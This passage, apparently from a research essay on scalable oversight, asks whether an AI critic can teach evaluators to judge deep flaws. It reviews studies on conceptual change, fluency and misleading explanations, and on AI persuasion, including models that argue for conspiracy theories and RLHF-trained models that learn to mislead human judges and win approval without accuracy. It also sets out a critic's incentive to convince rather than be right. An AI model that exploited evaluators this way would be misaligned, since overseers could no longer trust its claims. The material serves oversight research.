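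Conceptual change is harder than filling a gap in knowledge, partly because people with a wrong concept don't feel that anything is missing. A reader with a gap gets stuck and may ask a question, but a reader with a wrong concept uses it to interpret the explanation meant to replace it. Suppose an evaluator thinks of being an Oscar winner as a fixed fact about a person, like eye colour. If told that the study counts Henry Fonda as a winner for his whole life, this evaluator sees no problem, because Fonda was a winner.

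An evaluator who lacks a concept may answer the developer with "I can't tell", while one with a wrong concept confidently says "no".

### What makes people give up a conception

In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), Posner, Strike and colleagues proposed four conditions that usually must hold before people replace a central concept.

1. They are dissatisfied with the concept they have, because they have met problems that it can't solve.
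2. They find the new concept intelligible, which means being able to imagine how the world would look if it were right.
3. They find it plausible, given what else they know. Physicists before the twentieth century doubted geologists' estimates of the Earth's age because they knew of no way the sun could have shone for so long.
4. They expect it to be fruitful, by opening up new questions or applying to new cases.

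Posner and colleagues took these conditions from the philosophy of science and illustrated them with interviews about special relativity. The conditions are a reasoned proposal, not an experimental result, though they do suggest why a clear explanation can fail. Clarity helps with the second condition, but an evaluator who is satisfied with measuring lives from birth has no reason to look for a better method.

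One of the interviews shows that a clear explanation may do little to change a belief. A student read an account of why two clocks disagree and repeated it without hesitation, but never compared it with the different solution she had just attempted. A physics instructor who had never taught relativity remembered less of the same text, which he said he had been reading to sort out his own ideas, but he was closer than the student to changing his mind.

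### Wrong categories or loose fragments

Researchers disagree about what a wrong conception consists of. Chi argues that the most stubborn ones come from putting something in the wrong category. In *From things to processes*, Chi, Slotta and de Leeuw argue that students tend to think of light as a kind of matter, when it is a process. Correcting individual statements does little good, because the student fits each correction into the wrong category. Changing categories is especially hard for students who don't realise they need to, or who have no suitable category to move the idea into.

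This account fits the Oscar study well. Winning is an event that happens at a certain age, but the evaluator has treated it as a permanent trait. The terse critique quoted earlier, that winning is a "time-varying exposure", names the correct category but helps only people who already understand that category.

diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, defends a rival view called Knowledge in Pieces. On this view, most people have no theory to overthrow. They have many small intuitions, which Zirbel (2004), in *Framework for Conceptual Change*, describes as fragments that combine to form concepts. One such intuition is that being closer to something makes its effect stronger. It is right about campfires, but leads many people to say that summer is hot because the Earth is nearer the sun. diSessa describes a high school class that worked out a correct account of how objects reach the same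 temperature, largely on its own, by building on intuitions that earlier research had documented.

The two views suggest different ways to teach the evaluator. If the evaluator has the wrong category, the critic should teach the right one before discussing the flaw. If the evaluator has fragments, the critic should look for another intuition that already gives the right answer. The comparison with 80th birthday parties takes the second approach, since nearly everyone can see that the parties don't lengthen life. "Measure from birth" remains a good rule for calculating a country's life expectancy, so the evaluator only has to learn where it stops working.

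### Refutations and confident mistakes

In a refutation text, the writer states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an average benefit of 0.41 standard deviations over other texts, which would take an average reader to about the 66th percentile. Another meta-analysis, covering 76 studies, also found a consistent benefit, and none of the 26 features it examined made the benefit reliably larger or smaller.

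The evidence on correcting misinformation about science is more disputed. Chan and Albarracín's meta-analysis of 75 studies estimated the average effect of corrections at 0.11 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) reject that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Researchers agree more about what a good correction contains. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, a detailed counter-message with new information works better than just labelling a claim wrong.

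Confident mistakes are often the easiest to correct, though one might expect them to be the hardest. In 2001, Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe asked people general knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence, told them the right answers and later tested them again. People were more likely to correct the errors they had been most confident about. Psychologists call this hypercorrection and usually attribute it to surprise, which makes people pay more attention to the right answer. For example, someone certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia would be surprised to learn that it is Canberra.

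Refutation texts can have the same effect. In an experiment with teenagers, texts that refuted misconceptions corrected more of the errors the teenagers were confident about than texts that gave only the facts. The refutations made no difference for errors they were less sure of. The advantage for confident errors was clearer on true-or-false questions than on questions the teenagers had to answer in their own words.

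### Intuitions that remain after learning

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. In *Ghosts of Theories Past*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) asked what happens to people's early theories of nature after they learn better ones. According to Scientific American, in the version published in 2012, 150 college students judged 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Some statements agreed with intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", while others had the same form but contradicted it, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". Students were slower and less accurate on the statements that contradicted intuition. Shtulman and Young give another pair in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, "bricks have weight" and "bubbles have weight".

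People's old intuitions can still conflict with the science after they have lived with it for decades. Shtulman and a colleague compared 104 adults averaging about 20 years old with 48 averaging 65, and still found signs of the old intuitions in the older group, in ten areas of knowledge.

These results are compatible with hypercorrection, because the experiments measured different things. Shtulman and Valcarcel measured speed as well as accuracy, and a person can answer slowly and still be right. The kind of belief also matters. Replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" as Australia's capital changes one fact without changing the idea of a capital city, whereas the belief that the Earth stands still matches what people see every day. In later hypercorrection experiments, though, people who forgot the correct answer within a week tended to return to their confident error. *Knowledge transfer in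 the context of refutation texts* reports that readers could use a corrected belief in a new text immediately but not after a delay.

This is fairly encouraging for an evaluator who judges one flaw without hurrying, soon after the lesson, but less so for one who learns about immortal time bias on Monday and reviews 30 medical studies over the rest of the week.

Hypercorrection is also less encouraging for explanatory critiques than it seems, because people in those experiments deferred to the researchers who told them the right answer. An evaluator is supposed to judge whether the critic is right, and one who is confident in a wrong belief has a reason to conclude that the critic has made a mistake.

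### The Monty Hall problem

A famous example comes from a puzzle based on an American television game show. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a different door with a goat behind it and lets you switch to the remaining closed door. If both other doors hide goats, the host opens one at random. Should you switch?

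Switching wins two times in three, although most people say it makes no difference because they think the car is equally likely to be behind either of the two doors left. There are three equally likely cases, one for each door the car could start behind.

| Car is behind | Host opens | If you stay | If you switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or Door 3 | You win | You lose |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | You lose | You win |
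| Door 3 | Door 2 | You lose | You win |

A sceptic may answer that once the host has opened Door 3, the last case is impossible and the first two are equally likely. But they are not. If the car is behind Door 2, the host has to open Door 3. If it is behind Door 1, the host opens Door 3 only half the time. The odds that the car is behind Door 2 and not Door 1 are therefore

1 : 1/2 = 2 : 1

Marilyn vos Savant gave the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem in *Parade* magazine in 1990 and received about 10,000 letters, nearly 1,000 of them from people with doctorates. By her count, 92% of the letters from the general public and 65% of those from universities disagreed with her. One mathematician wrote, "You blew it, and you blew it big!" The printed question did not say that the host always reveals a goat, but vos Savant later wrote that nearly all her critics had understood the game she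 meant.

The table contains no ideas unfamiliar to a mathematician, so the inferential distance was zero, and the argument fits in a few lines. The letter writers still rejected it, so the fourth premise can fail even when the second and third hold.

Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians of the twentieth century, reacted the same way, according to his friend Andrew Vázsonyi. Erdős insisted that switching made no difference, and a diagram of the possible cases did not change his mind. Vázsonyi then had a computer play the game repeatedly. Erdős saw that switching won more often and reluctantly accepted the result, but complained that he still did not know why. A few days later, the mathematician Ron Graham gave him a reason he found satisfying. The story is one man's recollection, but it fits the first condition of Posner and colleagues. Erdős was still content with his belief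 when the diagram offered him an alternative, and he gave it up only after the simulation produced a result that it could not explain.

His intuition was also reasonable, since it is correct for a slightly different game. If the host opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat behind Door 3, he had a 1/2 chance of opening that door whether the car was behind Door 1 or Door 2, so the odds are 1 to 1 and switching gains nothing. An evaluator who understands why the host's knowledge matters would reject the false claim that switching helps in this second game, but one who has learned only that "you should always switch" would accept it.

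### Arguing with people who believe conspiracy theories

Many psychologists regarded belief in conspiracy theories as almost immune to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to change these beliefs had failed because they did not answer each believer's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, they asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory in three rounds of conversation, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something else. The conversations about the theory reduced belief by about 20%, with no significant rebound after ten days or two months.

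In 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

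A reduction of 20% is large for this field, but most people did not change sides. In the original analysis of the first study, 27% of believers fell below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the believers had been evaluators giving a yes-or-no verdict, nearly three-quarters would have given the same verdict as before. The effect was smaller, at about six points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview. Such attachment may be a bigger obstacle than confidence. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) tested similar conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed in election fraud, and the people with the strongest beliefs changed them the most.

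### What caused the change

*Just the facts* (2025), by the same three researchers, tested eight variations of the conversation with 1,297 participants. The conversations worked when the model was brief, when it offered information without trying to persuade, and when its messages openly stated the goal of changing people's minds. They failed only when the researchers told the model to give no counterevidence.

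A conversation with a language model is more effective than a fixed list of facts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about six points more than a list of the known facts did. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the model relied less on evidence and more on questions and advice not to jump to conclusions. Evidence may therefore matter most when plenty of it is available.

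*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people were responding to the speaker by telling some of its 955 participants that they were talking to an expert and others that it was an AI. The label made no significant difference. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that it did for theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 13 points when people thought they were debating a human and by 7 when they knew it was an AI, although the model had the same instructions in both cases. For those theories, some of the change was therefore deference to whoever people thought was speaking.

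### The same method with false claims

In all these experiments, the model argued for the better-supported side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. The 3,996 participants chose theories they were unsure about, and fact-checking classified 91% of these as false. In most of this paper's experiments, the models were allowed to lie.

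| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

With unconstrained models other than GPT-5.2, people moved roughly as far towards a falsehood as away from one. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, and lowered belief by 14 points.

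Large changes in belief were somewhat more common toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people started at 55 on average, so their belief had more room to fall than to rise. Misled participants' belief dropped below its starting level after a second conversation, in which they learned that the model had deceived them and saw its false claims rebutted.

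The experiments show that a critic's success in changing minds is no evidence that the critic is right, and this problem gets worse when explanations are deliberately deceptive. Because the participants were undecided, the experiments don't show that a model could talk a confident evaluator out of a true belief.

### Where a critic should start

A critic should ask a confident evaluator what they believe and why before saying that they are wrong. The rebuttal can then address the evaluator's actual reasons, as the conversations about conspiracy theories did. Asking may also reveal that the evaluator is right. In the Monty Hall problem, the critic could ask how the host decides which door to open. If the evaluator says "at random", their answer is correct for that version of the game, and the two of them only need to agree on the rules.

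If the disagreement remains, the critic can ask the evaluator to predict the result of a test that does not depend on the critic's word. Someone who thinks switching makes no difference should expect it to win about 15 games out of 30, and can play those games with three cups and a coin. The critic can ask someone who thinks it is fair to measure every life from birth what that method would show about people who hold an 80th birthday party. They will probably see that it would make the parties look good for health, which gives them their own reason to doubt the method. The critic can then suggest an alternative, such as measuring from the day of the win. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, corrections can be more persuasive when they include an alternative explanation.

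The critic should ask for such a prediction even when it is sure of the flaw. Suppose it has misread a study that already counts survival from the day of each win and compares the winner with living actors of the same age. If the critic asks what that method would show about people who hold an 80th birthday party, the evaluator can answer that it would compare them with other 80-year-olds and would not count their first 80 years as a benefit of the party. The evaluator then has good reason to keep their belief, and the critic should check its own claim before trying another explanation.

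## Explanations that convince without being correct

The fifth premise of the argument for teaching is that the evaluator is convinced because the explanation is right. This premise is in doubt because people also respond to qualities such as smooth writing, scientific detail and a good story, which a false explanation can also have.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier version of the study in which models argued for and against conspiracy theories, found that most of the models moved people about as far towards falsehoods as away from them. The paper also points out that true claims have more and better evidence behind them, which is some reason to expect the truth to have an advantage. Older research on how people judge explanations suggests why it had little or none with most of the models.

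### Smooth delivery

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two videos in which an instructor explained why calico cats are almost always female. In one video, the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke smoothly without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the smooth version expected to remember more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not do significantly better when tested.

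Psychologists use "fluency" to mean how easily people read or hear something. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures biased students' sense of how much they had learned without changing how much they learned. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues) reports the same result. However, *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) found that delivery can affect learning too.

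Fluency can also make a statement seem true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read ones true slightly more often. Few of them probably knew where Osorno is, so they had little else to base their judgment on, much like an evaluator facing a deep flaw.

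People who do not understand a subject often hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives a listener a clue. Language models write smoothly whether or not they are right, so an evaluator reading an AI critique loses that clue.

### Irrelevant science

Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested a different influence, irrelevant neuroscience, in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). They gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One of the findings described was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans and the brain areas involved, which added nothing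 to the logic.

Everyone preferred the good explanations on average. But people without training in neuroscience found explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. Students taking a neuroscience course responded the same way, even at the end of the semester, but experts did not. A semester is far longer than any lesson a critic could give, though the course was not designed to teach students to spot irrelevant neuroscience.

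Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015 in four experiments with 385 students. Irrelevant neuroscience impressed students more than irrelevant social science or physical science did, and pictures of brains had no further effect. Students who did well on tests of analytical thinking also showed the effect. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found a similar preference in other sciences for explanations that mention smaller or more basic parts, even when the mention is irrelevant. For example, an explanation of a biological finding could seem better if it mentioned chemistry.

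A critic could produce this effect without intending to mislead, for example by raising the mistaken objection that the Oscar study should have adjusted for the money winners earned after their awards.

> The study does not adjust for income after the award. Financial security lowers cortisol, a stress hormone that damages the lining of the arteries, so the reported survival advantage is confounded.

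The sentence about cortisol describes one way money might lengthen life, but it gives no reason to adjust for money. A lay evaluator may still feel that the critic has explained the problem more deeply.

### Memorable details

Irrelevant material can also make a correct explanation harder to learn from. Educational researchers call interesting but unnecessary information "seductive details". In one experiment, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a lesson on how lightning forms and added stories about people struck by lightning. Students who read the stories remembered less about how lightning forms and were worse at using the explanation to solve new problems.

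In 2020, Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope combined 58 studies of seductive details, which are interesting but irrelevant material, and found that including them reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation. The average reader of a text with such details would score at about the 37th percentile of those who read it without them.

In the Oscar critique, a seductive detail might be that Henry Fonda was too ill to attend the ceremony and his daughter Jane accepted the award for him. Readers would probably remember this, but it does not help them see why the years before the award should not count. Fonda's age when he won does help, although it is less moving.

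Fluency and irrelevant science can lead an evaluator to accept a false claim, while seductive details can leave an evaluator unable to judge a true claim that a plainer critique would have taught them to confirm. All three could raise a critique's ratings if developers asked evaluators which critiques they liked best.

### Explanations of wrong answers

Researchers long hoped that explanations would help people notice bad advice from an AI system. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so copying it would not have made them more accurate. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted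 phrases from the review or a short argument for the answer.

Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy over showing the AI's confidence alone. For beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often either way. For book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The AI's mistakes about books were shallow, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see them for themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

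Si, Goyal and colleagues used harder questions in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 people to judge claims written to fool readers, for instance that Neptune has more than 13 moons and only one spacecraft has visited it. Some people saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, some saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw only the claim.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
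|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Every claim was either true or false, so people who were correct on 35% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong agreed with ChatGPT on the other 65%. They were about 1.3 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so at these rates about 83% of the answers people accepted would be right. People with the Wikipedia passages did not see ChatGPT's answer, but they reached the same answer 79% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. Their agreement would have been better evidence that ChatGPT was right, but they took about two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

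With only 16 people in each group, these ratios are rough, but the reasons people gave support them. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT. When Si and colleagues showed people arguments for both sides, those people accepted fewer wrong answers but were no more accurate overall than people who were given the passages.

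Current models make fewer mistakes than the older ones in both studies, so people see fewer wrong explanations, but this doesn't make them any better at recognising the wrong ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate models' answers were when the answers came with the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match how sure the model was, people's confidence became more accurate.

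A critic needs more words to teach an evaluator about a deep flaw than to point out a shallow one. Because length can make an explanation more convincing without making it more correct, evaluators may place the most unearned confidence in the critiques they are least able to check.

### Explanations designed to mislead

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated the truth of news headlines or trivia statements, read messages from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the AI's messages were deceptive. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. Deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more than deceptive labels did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. Scoring well on a test of reflective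 thinking did not reliably protect people.

People found a deceptive explanation less credible when its reason would not have supported its conclusion even if true. Readers can often notice such a gap without knowing the subject. But they need facts about the subject to recognise that a plausible reason is false, and they usually lack those facts when a flaw is deep.

One of the study's examples is wrong. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, and the explanation it labels honest says the box has matte black paint. Flight recorders are bright orange, as the explanation labelled deceptive says. The researchers had each checked the explanations independently, with instruction from a professional fact-checker. If the experiment included this item, some of its results for trivia count a true explanation as deceptive. The results for headlines do not depend on it.

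An explanation can mislead without containing a false statement. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, arranged true fragments of news to suggest rumours the fragments did not establish. One set of posts placed a police officer at the start of the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and later reported the officer's death. An AI agent concluded that the officer had been the first victim. Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. The readers were AI agents, so people might do better or worse.

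The objection about winners' money has the same structure. Oscar winners do tend to earn more afterwards, richer people do tend to live longer, and the study did not adjust for those earnings. An evaluator who checks these three statements will find no error in them, because the mistake is in concluding from them that the study is flawed. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* makes the related theoretical point that even if a debater's claims are accurate and the judge reaches the right verdict, the debater can still influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which true claims to present.

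An AI system can warn people about manipulation by another. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in, after talking to an AI adviser. When the adviser had a hidden goal, people made the choice it was steering them towards 65.4% of the time. When another model read the conversation and privately warned them, this fell to 30.4%. The warning model was weaker than the adviser, which is encouraging for oversight of very capable models.

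The warnings also made people follow honest advisers less often, by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warning model sometimes wrongly flagged an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. An evaluator who rejects a critique because of such a warning is still deferring to a model, in this case the warning model instead of the critic. To confirm or reject the critic's claim themselves, they would need the warning to point them to something in the work that they could judge.

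### When explanations make checking easier

People sometimes reject an answer that an explanation supports. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations could reduce how often people accepted wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they stood to earn more for being right.

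This account fits the other results. A route drawn through a maze is easy to check because anyone can see whether it runs into a wall. ChatGPT's explanations of claims about Neptune gave people a reason to believe the answer but often no easy way to test it. The best explanatory critiques should work more like the route. An evaluator who understands the comparison with 80th birthday parties can check for themselves what the Oscar study counted. But they have to learn the lesson first, and a false lesson may feel much the same while they are learning it.

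A detailed explanation can also make an evaluator too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. The recommendations came alone or with an account of the checks the recommending model claimed to have made. Some accounts falsely stated that the model had verified the requirement its recommendation broke.

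The reviewing models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however detailed the account. But they rejected 60% of the good ones when given a detailed account, compared with 39% when given none. Most of this increase came from three models. One of them, a version of Qwen, went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96% with the most elaborate account, while two versions of Claude Opus changed much less.

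When models wrongly rejected a recommendation, about 60% of their stated reasons were that they could not tell which restaurant a customer review described. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this reason and greatly reduced wrongful rejections, although long accounts still made the three susceptible models more suspicious. In some of the remaining wrongful rejections, the model assumed that the restaurant failed a requirement because no review confirmed that it met it.

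The results are reassuring only about shallow errors, because the customer review that exposed each bad recommendation was always visible. They also come from AI reviewers, not people, judging 19 tasks. Still, they suggest that a critic should label each piece of evidence with the step it supports. An evaluator who can't connect the evidence to the argument may reject a true claim, or accept a false one because there seems to be a lot of evidence for it.

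### Training on approval

Most of these models were not trained to convince the people who judged them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each story answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

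| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, from judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, from general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the models learned to invent more convincing evidence and to defend wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs the models wrote before training, and still made more mistakes. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correctness, and those models misled people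 far less.

The experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training process cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the stories at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the argument was right.

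Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, and got the opposite result. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model and the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not explain all of the original result. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on users' feedback has already had this effect in deployed systems. They object that the experiment is weak evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

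The faulty set-up is still a useful model of oversight when flaws are deep. A reward model without access to the story can only score an argument by how it sounds, and an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to check a critique is in the same position. Developers can fix the reward model's problem by supplying the story, but an evaluator facing a deep flaw already has the text and needs to understand it.

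Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar effect with an AI judge. A model answered primary school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on the answers it had approved. To leave room for mistakes, Zhou stopped it from reasoning before it answered. Over the training, the share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of its answers that were correct stayed at about 20%. It approved about 96% of correct answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers it approved rose from 65% to 91%.

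Using other judges offered little protection. After training, a panel of three models from different developers still unanimously accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Telling the judge to solve the problem again helped only modestly, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only about 1%.

This remedy is promising for people too. An evaluator could similarly look for a flaw before reading the critic's verdict. But the remedy worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself. When Zhou tried it on programming tasks with a small model that got most of them wrong, the model became a worse judge. An evaluator who has not yet learned what reveals a deep flaw is similar to the small model, so the remedy could make their judgments worse too.

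### What the critic gains by convincing

An AI critic faces the same problem if developers reward it whenever the evaluator agrees. Suppose it earns one point for each claim that the evaluator accepts. Let a be the share of its claims that are true, T the share of true claims that the evaluator accepts, and F the share of false claims that the evaluator accepts. The critic's average reward per claim is

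a × T + (1 − a) × F

If the critic replaces ten false claims with ten true ones, it gains 10 × (T − F) points, where T and F are the rates at which the evaluator accepts true and false claims. If the evaluator accepts 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, the gain is six points. At the rates in Si and colleagues' experiment, 87% and 65%, the gain is about two. If the evaluator accepts both kinds equally often, the critic gains nothing by being right. The reward for accuracy therefore depends on the evaluator's ability to tell true claims from false ones, but for a deep flaw, the critic was supposed to teach that ability.

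The critic may lose points by teaching well. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true. An evaluator who accepts 95% of all claims, true or false, gives the critic 95 points. If a good lesson leads the evaluator to accept 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, the critic gets only 78 points, although the developer now learns much more from each acceptance.

Teaching does raise the critic's score if evaluators start out rejecting most of what they don't understand. An evaluator who accepts 40% of all claims gives the critic 40 points, and the same lesson would raise this to 78. But smoother, more impressive explanations would raise the score more than the lesson does if they could increase acceptance of every claim to 95%. They may also be easier to find in training, because they work for any claim, whereas each lesson has to fit a particular flaw and reader.

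Training does not always produce such a strategy. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a model called Gemma, approval rose without a rise in accuracy in only three of five runs. False explanations can also be convincing without such training, as the lone advisers in Carro and colleagues' experiment showed.

Developers can weaken the incentive by rewarding something other than agreement. They could have raters judge critiques against descriptions of known flaws, as McAleese and colleagues did, or reward a critic for how well evaluators do on a test after it teaches them. Both methods need flaws for which somebody already knows the right answer. A critic trained on such flaws may still teach honestly when it reports one that nobody else understands, but the evaluator's agreement would not show whether it did.

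## Knowing whether one has understood

An evaluator who does not understand a critique can still help the developer by answering "I can't tell". This works only if evaluators notice when they do not understand, which is the sixth premise of the argument for teaching. People are usually poor at judging whether they have understood an explanation they have just read, although psychologists have found ways to make them better at it.

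### Judged understanding and tested understanding

Metacomprehension accuracy is how well people's judgments of their own understanding match their results on a test of it. To measure it, researchers ask a person to read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. They then calculate the correlation between that person's ratings and scores. A common measure is gamma, which compares the texts two at a time. A pair agrees if the person scored higher on the text they rated higher, and disagrees if they scored lower on it. Leaving out ties,

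gamma = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

Suppose an evaluator reads four critiques.

| Critique | Evaluator's rating of their own understanding | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3 out of 5 |
| B | 70% | 4 out of 5 |
| C | 60% | 1 out of 5 |
| D | 40% | 2 out of 5 |

Of the six possible pairs, four agree and two disagree (A with B, and C with D), so gamma is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. A perfect ranking would give 1, and ratings unrelated to the scores would give about 0.

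Most people do slightly worse than this evaluator. In *Metacomprehension*, Dunlosky and Lipko (2007) reviewed more than two decades of research and called people's accuracy at judging their own understanding "quite poor". In 2020, Prinz, Golke and Wittwer pooled the available studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between judged and actual understanding. If this is read as a gamma, people can tell which of two texts they understood better about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

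People can't observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it from clues such as how familiar the subject is, how easy the text is to read and how many details they remember. These clues are weak evidence of whether people could use the ideas to work out something new. A reader of the Oscar critique may remember that Henry Fonda won only months before he died without seeing why the timing matters.

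Gamma measures only how well people rank texts. The evaluator in the table could lower every rating by 30 points without changing gamma. But an evaluator with a single critique has nothing to rank and needs to know whether they understand it well enough to judge it. Psychologists call this absolute accuracy, and they have done much less research on how to improve it.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

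People also overestimate how well they can explain things. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002, using a procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

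People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain how something worked. The drop was about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies combined. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge less for facts such as capital cities, the plots of films, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

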